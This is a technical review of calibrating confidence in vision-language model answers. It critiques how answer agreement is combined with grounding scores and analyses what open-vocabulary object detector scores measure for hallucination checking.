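A grounding score doesn't measure how consistently the answering model responds to a repeated question. A model that gives the same answer 20 times is usually more likely to be right than one that gives ten different answers. Padhi and colleagues multiplied a measure of this agreement by a grounding score. They report calibration errors as low as 0.004, but their published settings suggest that the lowest errors came from confidence scores that were almost the same for every question.

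### Four measures of agreement

Padhi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and compared four measures of how much the answers agree. Lexical similarity is the average word overlap across all pairs of answers. Predictive entropy uses the probabilities the model gave its own answers and is high when many answers are about equally probable.

The other two measures first sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. A language model checks whether one answer follows from another, and two answers belong together if each follows from the other. NumSets is the number of groups. Semantic entropy also takes into account how probable each group is:

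$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose 14 of 20 answers name the lung, 4 the liver and 2 the heart. If we use each group's share of the answers as its probability, the semantic entropy is 0.80. If all 20 answers name the lung, the entropy is zero, whatever the image shows.

The combined formula needs an agreement value between 0 and 1, and Padhi and colleagues don't explain how they converted entropies and counts. One option is to divide the entropy by its largest possible value for that number of samples, as *Uncertainty-o* (2025) does. With 20 samples the maximum is log 20, or 3.0, so the uncertainty in the example is 0.27 and the agreement is 0.73. A similar conversion for the count of three groups gives an agreement of 1 − 2/19, or 0.89. Neither value is a measured probability of being correct, so both will probably have large calibration errors before any fitting.

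How well agreement ranks answers depends on the model and the task. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested twelve vision-language models with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.71. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the ten answers formed only 1.4 groups on average, so at least 58% of the questions must have had a single group. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so it can't rank them against each other. A refinement called kernel language entropy replaces the groups with graded links between answers. It raised the average AUROC to 0.74, and the gain came from free-form answers.

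Agreement seems to be a weaker signal for LLaVA-Med, the medical model that Padhi and colleagues used. In *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues, 2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 for this model on Slake, a set of questions about medical scans.

### Errors that repeat

Agreement doesn't help when a model repeats a wrong answer, as LLaVA-Med did in 25 of the 75 cases that Padhi and colleagues checked by hand. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in text-only language models. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer other errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

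Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 when the only wrong answers in the test were self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. The drop follows almost by definition, since self-consistent errors were selected for their lack of variation. More usefully, a second model often doesn't share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

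Tan and colleagues then trained one small classifier on the internal activations of the answering model and another on those of a second model that read the same question and answer. They combined the two outputs using a weight chosen on validation data. Adding Llama 3.1 70B as the second model raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.825 to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model instead, the AUROC was 0.869, and the best weight for the answering model's classifier was zero.

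These results support adding a second model, though they come from text-only questions and classifiers trained on labelled answers. Errors may overlap more when CLIP checks LLaVA's answers, because LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder.

### The combined formula

Let $A$ be the agreement among the 20 answers and $G$ their average grounding score. The combined confidence is

$$\text{Conf} = A \times G^{1/T} + C.$$

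If LLaVA-Med answers "lung" all 20 times when shown a brain scan, $A$ is 1. With a grounding score of 0.1, $T$ = 1 and $C$ = 0, the confidence is 0.1. The product is high only if the answers agree with one another and fit the image.

The parameter $T$ controls how much the grounding score counts. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.25 when $T$ is 0.5 and 0.71 when $T$ is 2. Padhi and colleagues call this temperature scaling, but here a higher $T$ raises the confidence instead of lowering it as in ordinary temperature scaling. The constant $C$ compensates for the decrease caused by multiplying two numbers below 1.

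They fitted $T$ and $C$ on 20% of the questions, tested on the other 80%, and averaged the results over five random splits. They don't say what the fit optimised. If it was ECE, minimising it would not favour an informative confidence over a constant equal to the base rate.

Since $G$ is an average over all 20 answers, the result describes the question rather than any particular answer. If 12 answers name the lung and 8 name the liver, an average of 0.5 doesn't show which organ the grounding model found. A user who sees only one answer would need the score for that answer.

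### The reported calibration errors

The experiments covered two tasks. LLaVA-1.5 answered questions about everyday photographs from VQAv2, and LLaVA-Med answered the English test questions in Slake, which concern CT, MRI and X-ray images. For comparison, Padhi and colleagues also scaled the agreement by itself, as $A^{1/T}$. These are the ECEs on VQAv2:

| Agreement measure | Unscaled | Scaled | With GroundedSAM | With CLIP | With Llama 3.2 Vision | With Qwen2-VL |
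|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 0.169 | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.061 |
| NumSets | 0.410 | 0.246 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.125 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.445 | 0.190 | 0.115 | 0.117 | 0.096 | 0.119 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.073 |

On Slake, they used BiomedCLIP, Llama 3.2 Vision and a small version of Qwen2-VL trained on medical data:

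| Agreement measure | Unscaled | Scaled | With BiomedCLIP | With Llama 3.2 Vision | With medical Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| NumSets | 0.426 | 0.201 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.132 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.390 | 0.215 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.217 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.376 | 0.222 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.247 |

Adding a grounding score gave a lower ECE than scaling in 25 of the 28 combinations. The three exceptions all involve the medical version of Qwen2-VL, even though Slake is a medical data set. Padhi and colleagues suggest that the synthetic data used to train that model may be the cause.

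Another possible explanation is that no choice of $T$ can correct a verifier that accepts too many answers. Each verifier's answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" or "not sure", and raising 0 or 1 to a power doesn't change it. If a verifier accepts the same wrong answer all 20 times, $G$ is 1 at any $T$, and the confidence is $A + C$, which is higher than the agreement alone. This explanation is hard to check because the paper doesn't list the fitted settings for this model.

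### Nearly the same confidence for every medical question

The fitted settings for BiomedCLIP on Slake were $T$ = 0.1 and $C$ = 0.2 for all four agreement measures. With these settings, the formula raises the grounding score to the tenth power, so a score of 0.4 becomes about 0.0001. The confidence then lies between 0.2000 and 0.2001 whether or not the answers agree.

Whether this happened depends on the range of BiomedCLIP's scores, which Padhi and colleagues don't report. They describe the scores as similarities between the answer and the image, and *BiomedCLIP* (2023) uses cosine similarity to match figures with captions. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), the average cosine similarity between a chest X-ray and its own text was 0.41 in one data set and 0.45 in another, while an entirely black image scored about 0.27.

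Gupta and colleagues also searched for images that score as high as possible. They started from black images and kept any change to a pixel that raised the similarity to a radiology report. After changes to about 1% of the pixels, the average cosine was 0.51, higher than for the real X-rays, although the images showed no recognisable anatomy. Even that would hardly affect the combined confidence:

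| BiomedCLIP score | Tenth power | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (black image) | 0.000002 | 0.200 |
| 0.41 (X-ray and its report) | 0.0001 | 0.200 |
| 0.51 (image altered to score high) | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

If the scores on Slake were ordinary cosines, the output was therefore almost exactly 0.2 for every question. This is an inference from the settings, because the paper does not list the confidences, but the results fit it in two ways.

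The choice of agreement measure made almost no difference to the final ECE. The four measures started with ECEs from 0.031 to 0.426 and ended between 0.004 and 0.008. A formula that multiplies the agreement by nearly zero would produce this pattern.

Second, the reported ECEs are lower than one would expect even from a perfectly calibrated confidence that varies between questions. Each test used about 849 of the 1,061 questions in the English test set. If the confidences were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold about 85 questions, and chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.03. By contrast, a constant confidence of 0.2 would have an average ECE of about 0.005 if exactly 20% of all the answers were correct. These figures assume that each answer is graded as either right or wrong.

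This explanation requires an accuracy close to 20%, but the evidence for that is less clear. Padhi and colleagues write that LLaVA-Med got most questions wrong, but they show its accuracy only as a histogram. *Advancing High Resolution Vision-Language Models in Biomedicine* (2024) reports better results for a version of LLaVA-Med with the same underlying language model. Without training on Slake, this version answered 57% of the closed-ended questions correctly. Its answers to open-ended questions contained 42% of the words in the reference answers.

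*VIHD* (2026) reports that 416 of the 1,061 questions are closed-ended. At 57% accuracy on those, 22% of all answers would be correct even if every open-ended answer were wrong. An overall accuracy of 20% would therefore require stricter grading or a less accurate version of the model. Strict grading is plausible, because Padhi and colleagues don't explain how they graded the Slake answers.

It is also possible that they rescaled the BiomedCLIP scores before using them. In a passage that covers both BiomedCLIP and Llama 3.2 Vision, they mention two or three questions with a confidence above 0.5. At these settings, BiomedCLIP could produce such a confidence only with a score of about 0.89 or more, far outside the range that Gupta and colleagues measured. But even if those confidences came from BiomedCLIP, they would account for only two or three of about 849 questions.

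BiomedCLIP's scores might still help identify which answers are right, because a fit that minimises ECE could discard a useful score.

### CLIP on everyday photographs

The fitted settings for CLIP on VQAv2 leave more room for variation. The table shows the lowest and highest possible confidence for a CLIP similarity of 0.25, as agreement goes from 0 to 1:

| Agreement measure | $T$ | $C$ | Possible confidence | ECE |
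|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.045 |
| NumSets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.143 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.71 | 0.117 |
| Semantic entropy | 4.7 | 0.1 | 0.10 to 0.84 | 0.038 |

In the first three rows, the constant $C$ makes up most of the confidence. With $C$ = 0.5, the formula can't produce a confidence below 0.5, but Padhi and colleagues attribute the concentration of lexical similarity confidences above 0.5 to LLaVA's high accuracy.

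With NumSets, the confidence is nearly constant but at the wrong level. Since LLaVA answered most questions correctly, the ECE of 0.143 is probably mostly the difference between this confidence level and LLaVA's accuracy, which would put the accuracy between about 0.64 and 0.71. A larger $C$ would close most of the gap. The fitted $C$ was 0.5 in 13 of the 16 combinations on VQAv2 and never higher, which suggests that 0.5 was the largest value the search allowed.

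Giving every answer the same constant confidence would probably have produced a lower ECE than any of the 16 combinations. If that constant were LLaVA's accuracy on 2,000 validation questions, the ECE on 8,000 test questions would typically be about 0.01, while the lowest reported ECE is 0.029. The paper doesn't include this comparison.

Semantic entropy is the interesting exception, because the confidence can vary widely with agreement. But CLIP has little influence on it. As the similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the factor that multiplies the agreement rises only from 0.71 to 0.77. The formula is then close to

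$$\text{Conf} \approx 0.74\,A + 0.1,$$

which uses no information from the image. This lowers the confidence for complete agreement from 1 to 0.84 and raises it for complete disagreement from 0 to 0.10.

The scaled agreement in the comparison can't make this correction, because $A^{1/T}$ is always 1 when $A$ is 1. If the model is right on 85% of the questions where all its answers agree, no value of $T$ can reduce the confidence on those questions to 0.85. This may be why scaling lowered the ECE of semantic entropy only from 0.1080 to 0.1078. Some of the further fall to 0.038, perhaps most of it, may come from the extra constant and the nearly fixed multiplier. A fairer comparison would scale the agreement alone with two fitted parameters, as Platt scaling does.

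### Confidences above 1

Adding a constant can also push the confidence above 1. With Llama 3.2 Vision and lexical similarity on VQAv2, $C$ is 0.5, so if the verifier accepts all 20 answers and their lexical similarity is 0.8, the formula gives 1.3. Padhi and colleagues don't mention a cap. Code that sorts confidences into bins between 0 and 1 could leave questions with confidences above 1 out of the ECE, which would make the ECE hard to interpret.

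An invented example shows that this is a problem even with a good verifier. Suppose all 20 answers agree on each of 100 questions, and the agreed answer is correct for 60 of them. If the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 correct answers and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, about 87% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 16% of the rejected ones.

The AUROC is 0.85, so the verifier adds a lot of information that agreement can't provide. But the formula can't produce the right confidences. Rejected answers get $C$, which can be 0.16, and accepted answers then get 1.16 instead of 0.87. A logistic curve with a separate weight for each input would not have this problem:

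$$\text{Conf} = \sigma(a A + g G + b)$$

The fitted weight $g$ would also give a first indication of whether the grounding score helps once agreement is known.

### Answers without their questions

The prompt for the verifiers contains the image and the answer but not the question. It describes the answer as a short statement about a specific part of the image and asks whether it is accurate. This can work for a full sentence such as "The scan shows a lung", but many answers in VQAv2 are a single word.

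One of the paper's examples asks whether most of the people in a photograph are wearing hats, and the correct answer is "No". A verifier given only "No" has nothing to check. Another example asks for the colour of an engine, and the correct answer is "Red". A verifier given only "Red" might accept it because of a red sign elsewhere in the picture, even if the engine were blue.

The similarity models and GroundedSAM also receive only the answer, so this problem affects every grounding model in the experiments. One solution is to have a language model first turn the question and answer into a statement, as Ahmadi and Agrawal did when they tested CLIPScore. A verifier can check a statement such as "Most of the people are not wearing hats", although CLIP would still have trouble with the negation.

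The low ECEs are harder to attribute to grounding because the grounding model's input omits the question. If many of the answers are unclear without it, the better calibration more likely comes from the fitted constants.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Padhi and colleagues report ECE but no AUROC or Brier score, so their results can't show whether grounding improved the ranking of answers. ECE can miss differences in ranking, as Seifi and colleagues found when they converted the scores of each method they tested into probabilities and compared them with a constant prediction of the error rate. Every method had an ECE of 0.11 to 0.13, the same as the constant, but the Brier score separated the methods and ranked them much as AUROC did.

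A study should also test each part of a combined method separately. *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) combines a textual check with a visual one. The visual check blacks out the region of the scan that a claim refers to and queries the model again. If the model still makes the claim, it probably didn't base the claim on that region.

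On chest X-ray reports, the textual check alone had an F1 score of 0.599, and the visual check alone had 0.546. Combining them gave 0.611, only slightly better than the textual check alone. Zhou and colleagues also report that the full method had an AUROC of 0.69 for LLaVA-Med on one set of radiology questions, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy.

For agreement and grounding scores, the decisive experiment would compare four confidences on the same test questions:

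1. A constant equal to the accuracy on the validation questions.
2. A logistic curve fitted to agreement only.
3. A logistic curve fitted to agreement and the grounding score.
4. The same curve as in 3, fitted after shuffling the grounding scores among the questions.

If the third confidence has a better Brier score and AUROC than the second and fourth, the grounding scores add information. If its only advantage is a lower ECE than unscaled agreement, they may add nothing. The grounding model should receive either both the question and the answer or a statement that combines them.

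The most informative comparison would use only the questions where all 20 answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy is zero on these questions, so only the grounding score could separate right answers from wrong ones. If a third of LLaVA-Med's answers on Slake are repeated errors, as in the hand-checked sample, the English test set contains about 350 of them. Comparing these with even 100 repeated correct answers would be enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.6 from guessing.

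## What the score of an object detector measures

An open-vocabulary detector seems better suited than CLIP to checking whether an image contains a particular object, because it searches for that object. The GroundedSAM check in the previous section used Grounding DINO, which is such a detector. But researchers mostly test detectors on how well they place boxes, and a box's score is not the probability that the object is present.

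### How a detector scores a box

OWL-ViT and its successor, OWLv2, work much like CLIP, but on parts of an image. An image encoder turns each patch into a vector $v_i$ with a predicted box, and a text encoder turns the query into a vector $y$. The score of box $i$ is

$$s_i = \sigma(h(v_i, y)),$$

where $h$ is a learned measure of similarity and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.

Grounding DINO mixes the query's words into the image features before it scores 900 candidate boxes, so the score for one object can depend on which other objects the query names. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on 4,400 forest images without people in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*. With the query "person" and a threshold of 0.25, Grounding DINO returned 3,977 false boxes, 74% of them on belongings such as bags and shoes. When the query also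 named five kinds of belongings, the number of false "person" boxes fell to 1,467.

OWLv2 returned no false boxes with either query, but its scores tend to be low, so a threshold of 0.25 may also reject many real people.

*The Cost of Omission* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) reports the same problem in everyday photographs. In one example, a large version of Grounding DINO searched for eight kinds of objects, including bowls, and labelled a vase as a bowl with a score of 0.294. The error disappeared when the query also included seven names that CLIP had proposed for the scene. Across 5,000 photographs, the detector put one of the eight queried labels on 52% of the objects whose names were not in the query. Adding the proposed names reduced this to 10%. These figures include boxes with scores just above 0.05, so a stricter threshold would give fewer errors.

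Checking a response by searching only for the objects it mentions means using the kind of short query that caused these errors. If the response mentions a bowl that isn't there, the query will contain "bowl" but perhaps not "vase".

### Placement and presence

A detector's box is right if the object is present and the box fits it. These are separate conditions:

$$P(\text{box } i \text{ is right}) = P(\text{object present}) \times P(\text{box } i \text{ fits} \mid \text{object present}).$$

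Researchers usually count a box as fitting if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. They usually summarize a detector's performance with average precision, which ranks boxes by score and is higher when correct boxes come first.

Judging the response "There is a dog on the sofa" first requires knowing whether there is a dog. A loose box around a real dog would still support the response, even though it would fail the overlap test. But if the detector mistook a cat for a dog, its box would support a false statement, however tightly it fit the cat. A test in which the detector searches only for objects known to be in the image can't measure this second kind of error.

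### The highest of many scores

A common way to score a whole image is to take the highest box score, but this can give an absent object a higher score than a present one. A small object that is present may have only one or two well-placed boxes, with low scores. If the object is absent, hundreds of boxes still cover other parts of the image, and the image can score high if any one of them resembles the query.

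Suppose a wrong box exceeds the threshold with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. With 900 boxes, the probability that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^{900}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, this probability is 59%, so a detector that wrongly accepts one box in a thousand would accept most absent objects. If a real object's own box passes the threshold 60% of the time, the detector accepts 84% of the objects that are present, because a wrong box can pass for those too. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that the object is present by only 1.4. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.0001, the detector accepts 9% of absent objects and 63% of present ones, so an acceptance multiplies the odds by 7.4. Real boxes overlap and tend to err together, so there are effectively fewer than 900 chances for a wrong box to pass, but the problem of accepting absent objects remains.

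*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) uses the highest detection score in simulated scenes where a robot looks for a named food item, such as a soup can, with 3 to 12 other items placed in front of it. The target was visible in every scene with 3 other items but in only 12% of scenes with 12. Grounding DINO's mean score was 0.40 in both cases.

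When 12 items hid the target, the score still exceeded He's threshold of 0.35 in 91% of scenes, but the boxes in those scenes were all on other objects of the same category. The score's AUROC for separating visible from hidden targets was 0.50, no better than guessing, while OWLv2's was 0.76.

These scores would be reasonable evidence for "There is a can on the table", since there was one, but poor evidence for a statement about a particular can. Checking a response such as "The can behind the milk carton is open" requires identifying the right can, and a category name in the query doesn't identify it.

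### Large objects and specific names score higher

Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, measured how the size of an object and the wording of the query affect its score. They took 80 images for each of eight categories from COCO, a standard set of photographs, which gave 640 image-category pairs. The query was "a" followed by the category name. These are the mean scores for objects of under 32 × 32 pixels and of at least 96 × 96 pixels:

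| Detector | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| OWL-ViT | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| YOLO-World | 0.15 | 0.62 |

Grounding DINO's mean score for medium-sized objects was 0.32. Its mean score also rose with object size on LVIS, a data set with 1,203 categories, from 0.11 for small objects to 0.30 for large ones.

With a single threshold, the detector therefore misses small objects much more often than large ones. In the COCO images, it found 70% of large objects at a threshold of 0.35, but it took a threshold of 0.19 to find 30% of small ones. A user who rejects every response whose object scores below 0.35 would reject most true statements about small objects.

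To test how wording affects the score, Soon and Hsieh kept the image and box fixed and made the query more general. For a dog, the queries were "a dog", "a pet", "an animal" and "an object". Averaged over the eight categories, Grounding DINO's score for large objects fell from 0.40 with the most specific query to 0.19 with the most general. All four descriptions of the dog are true, so a vague response can score much lower than a specific one even when both are correct.

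For small objects, the score fell from 0.17 to 0.07. In log-odds, that drop is about 1.0, compared with 1.1 for large objects, so wording seems to matter about equally for both. Soon and Hsieh instead describe the smaller drop in raw score as a floor effect, in which low scores leave little room for wording to matter. The similar drops in log-odds suggest that a calibration curve with separate offsets for size and wording could correct much of the difference.

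Even synonyms can get different scores. In an example from *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026), OWL-ViT drew the same box around a person for "human" and "person", but scored it 0.087 for "human" and 0.199 for "person". A threshold of 0.10 would accept the box only for "person". OWLv2 was much less sensitive to wording. On COCO images, the gap in average precision between the best and worst of several equivalent wordings was 5 points for OWLv2 and 23 for Grounding DINO. Averaging over several queries is one possible remedy.

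### Why size might matter

Soon and Hsieh suggest that a detector averages image features over the pixels of a region. With fewer pixels, random noise in the features cancels out less, and the region's vector points further from the direction of the matching text. If $a$ is the region's area in pixels, $\theta$ the angle to the text without noise and $\kappa$ the amount of noise, the expected score is roughly

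$$E[s \mid a] \approx \cos\theta \left(1 - \frac{\kappa}{2a}\right).$$

They attribute the effect of wording to CLIP's training, which brings images of dogs close to "a dog" but connects "an object" only loosely to images of almost everything.

The formula for size doesn't fit Soon and Hsieh's own results well. It predicts that scores rise quickly among small objects and then level off. If small, medium and large objects typically cover, say, 500, 4,000 and 30,000 pixels, the rise from small to medium should be about eight times the rise from medium to large. But Grounding DINO's mean score rose by 0.14 from small to medium and by 0.20 from medium to large. Soon and Hsieh acknowledge that resolution and background clutter may contribute, and these explanations seem at least as plausible as noise.

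### A correction for size and its cost

Soon and Hsieh propose to raise the scores of smaller objects without using any labels:

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = s^{1/T}, \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(\log s) \text{ in the size group}}{\text{Var}(\log s) \text{ among large objects}}}$$

The estimated $T$ was 1.28 for small objects and 1.06 for medium ones. A small object's score of 0.18 then becomes 0.26, still half the mean score of large objects.

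On 79 image-category pairs with both small and large objects, the correction raised the share of small objects found among the ten highest-scoring boxes from 34.7% to 41.5%. It also lowered ECE for small objects from 0.102 to 0.047. But average precision over all boxes ranked together fell from 0.500 to 0.476, because the correction also raised the scores of small boxes that were wrong.

Soon and Hsieh also conclude that choosing thresholds by size can't solve the problem. But using the best threshold for each size raised the F1 score by 0.102 for large objects, which shows that separate thresholds can help. The score rose by only 0.001 for small objects, but this may only mean that the common threshold was already close to the best one for them.

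All of these results concern box placement. Soon and Hsieh define the ideal score as the probability that a box overlaps the true one by at least half, and searched only for categories that were in the image. They show that true statements about small objects get low scores, but they don't show how high absent objects score. A developer would need both sets of scores to choose a threshold for judging responses. An absent object also has no size, so the correction would have to use the size of whatever box the detector returned.

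### Thresholds on cowpea plants

Outside everyday photographs, the right threshold is even harder to guess. Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, searched for cowpea flowers in 500 synthetic images and 268 real ones. They chose each model's threshold to maximise the F1 score on the synthetic images:

| Model | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 0.41 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.30 |
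| YOLO-World | 0.24 |
| OWLv2 | 0.10 |

A threshold of 0.5 would remove nearly all detections by OWLv2 and YOLO-World. The right threshold also depends on the query, because the same object may score 0.78 with one prompt and 0.15 with another. Lundqvist and colleagues applied thresholds from synthetic data to real photographs. They warn that scores may be distributed differently in real photographs, but they did not measure how far the best thresholds moved.

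A detector can locate an object even when the query misnames it. In the study's real photographs, the targets were flowers, but OWLv2's average precision was almost zero for "a flower" and 0.35 for "a closed bud". Lundqvist and colleagues suspect this is because buds tend to be small in OWLv2's training images, as the flowers were in these photographs. The boxes OWLv2 drew for "a closed bud" would therefore be poor evidence for a response that called the flowers closed buds.

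### Accuracy above a threshold and accuracy at it

Choosing a threshold by its accuracy on labelled data is an older idea. *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Yang, Neary and Topcu, 2024) used Grounded-SAM, the same combination of models as GroundedSAM, to check conditions such as "traffic light is green" before a controller acted. The controller treated a condition as true if its score was above 0.45, treated it as false if the score was below 0.2, and waited if the score was in between. In one test, the detector labelled a red light as green with a score of 0.4, so the controller correctly waited.

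Yang and colleagues chose these thresholds using labelled driving scenes, where 98.3% of detections above 0.45 and 97.5% of results below 0.2 were right. They took the lower figure as the minimum probability that any one decision is correct. For five decisions in a row, this gives 0.975⁵, or 88%.

But 98.3% is an average over all scores above 0.45, and detections just above the threshold are probably less accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 detections above 0.45:

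| Score | Detections | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Above 0.55 | 950 | 943 | 99.3% |
| All above 0.45 | 1,000 | 983 | 98.3% |

A detection with a score of 0.46 then has about an 80% chance of being right, not 98.3%. More generally, let $N(t)$ be the number of detections above $t$, $n(t)$ the number per unit of score at $t$, and $A(t)$ the accuracy of all detections above $t$. The accuracy at $t$ itself is

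$$a(t) = A(t) - A'(t)\,\frac{N(t)}{n(t)}.$$

If accuracy rises as the threshold gets stricter, $A'(t)$ is positive and $a(t)$ is below $A(t)$. The difference between $a(t)$ and $A(t)$ is largest, and hardest to measure, when few detections lie near the threshold.

The average also changes with the mix of scores. If half of the accepted detections had scores between 0.45 and 0.55, overall accuracy in the example would fall to about 90%, even though accuracy at each score stayed the same. This could easily happen when a developer moves to images with smaller objects. Yang and colleagues assume that the validation images come from the same distribution as the images the controller will process, but they reused the thresholds and the 97.5% figure for a robot arm sorting coloured blocks, apparently without new labelled images.

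To decide whether to trust one detection, a developer should estimate accuracy among detections with similar scores or fit a calibration curve. Conformal methods can guarantee an average error rate, but they don't give the accuracy of a borderline detection.

### A separate score for presence

SAM 3, a model from Meta, separates presence from placement. It takes a short noun phrase and marks every matching object in an image. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, added a component that looks at the whole image and estimates only whether the named thing is there. Each candidate region then gets a score for how well it matches, assuming that the thing is present. The final score is the product:

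$$s_i = P(\text{present}) \times P(\text{region } i \text{ matches} \mid \text{present}).$$

One can use the presence score, rather than the highest of many box scores, to judge whether a response names a real object.

Carion and colleagues measured SAM 3's decisions about whether an object was present with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for guessing. The separate component raised the coefficient from 0.77 to 0.82, while the measure of how well SAM 3 marked objects that were present fell slightly, from 65.4 to 63.4. Training data had a larger effect. In another experiment, they added up to 30 phrases per image that named absent but easily confused things, a kind of phrase that is rare in CLIP's training. The coefficient rose from 0.44 to 0.68, and the measure of how well objects were marked hardly changed.

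Carion and colleagues count only predictions with scores above 0.5, which they say enforces good calibration. This rule rewards models for which 0.5 is a good threshold, but it doesn't show that 70% of the things with a presence score of 0.7 are really there. The best threshold for SAM 3 on the cowpea flowers was 0.41, so the threshold may need adjusting for a new task.

### Misleading names

*From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether segmentation models reject names that are wrong but plausible. Its benchmark, CAFE, has 2,146 edited images, each with a valid name and a misleading one for the same object. Some edits change the object's surface, for example by giving a suitcase a giraffe's pattern (the misleading name is "giraffe"). Others change the surroundings, for example by putting a teddy bear in snow ("polar bear"), or the material, for example by turning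 an aeroplane into a cloud of the same shape ("real airplane").

The paper reports how often each model accepted a misleading name. The table below gives the share of valid names accepted, which can be calculated from the reported Matthews coefficients because each image has one valid and one misleading name. Dividing this share by the share of misleading names accepted gives the factor by which an acceptance multiplies the odds that a name is valid.

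| Model | Threshold | Valid names accepted | Misleading names accepted | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 0.5 | 80% | 21.2% | 3.8 |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 0.2 | 80% | 23.6% | 3.4 |
| OpenSeeD | 0.15 | 49% | 14.9% | 3.3 |
| YOLO-World | 0.15 | 89% | 47.6% | 1.9 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 0.2 | nearly 100% | 94.5% | 1.1 |

Grounded SAM 2, which uses Grounding DINO to find objects, accepted almost everything, so its acceptances carry almost no information. This may be partly because its threshold of 0.2 is well below the 0.30 that worked best for Grounding DINO on cowpea flowers. Liang and colleagues chose the thresholds for all models except SAM 3 based on the models' results on LVIS. A higher threshold would reject more misleading names, but also some valid ones. OpenSeeD accepted the fewest misleading names in the table but rejected about half of the valid ones.

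SAM 3 accepted only 10.3% of misleading names after surface edits and 7.9% after changes of surroundings, but 66.3% after changes of material. For the images with changed materials, it accepted only about 42% of the valid names, so it was more likely to accept a misleading name such as "real airplane" than a valid one such as "cloud". Its presence score can evidently reflect an object's shape even when the material contradicts the name.

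In almost all of SAM 3's false acceptances, the region it returned overlapped the edited object. Checking the region's placement would not have caught these errors, because only the name was wrong.

People selected these cases to be misleading, so the rates don't measure how often SAM 3 accepts an ordinary absent object. They may be more relevant to responses from vision-language models, whose errors also tend to be plausible. But few real photographs show clouds shaped like aeroplanes, so the results for surface and surroundings are probably a better guide to those responses than the overall rate.

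Liang and colleagues also let GPT-5.5 use SAM 3 as a tool, so that it could zoom in on the regions SAM 3 returned and reject them. This reduced false acceptances from 21.2% to 13.5% overall and from 66.3% to 29.2% for changes of material, but increased them from 7.9% to 12.0% for changes of surroundings. GPT-5.5's instructions also warned that surfaces, surroundings or materials might have been altered, and gave the example that a marble statue of a person is not a person. An agent without these hints might improve less on SAM 3.

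## Checking objects named in a response with several detector queries

Researchers have used object detectors to check the responses of vision-language models since at least 2023. *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3.5 to list the objects in a response and Grounding DINO to look for and count each one. A question-answering model then checks attributes such as colour, and GPT-3.5 corrects the text. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents UNIHD, which splits a response into claims and picks tools for each one, such as Grounding DINO for objects and a web search for facts. GPT-4V or Gemini then gives the verdict. Because open-vocabulary detectors sometimes report absent objects, *Pelican* (Sahu, Sikka and Divakaran, 2024) confirms Grounding DINO's detections with a question-answering model and YOLO, a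 detector with a fixed list of categories. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) compares the objects in a caption with those in human reference captions and those found by a detector.

The detector sometimes contributed little to these systems. On claims about images, GPT-4V had an average F1 score of 79.1 without tools and 81.6 with UNIHD's tools. ALOHa's average precision on the HAT captions was 48.6 with the detector and 48.4 without it. Petryk and colleagues add that ALOHa does worse than CLIPScore when there are no reference captions and it has to rely on the detector alone.

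### Two tests of object hallucination

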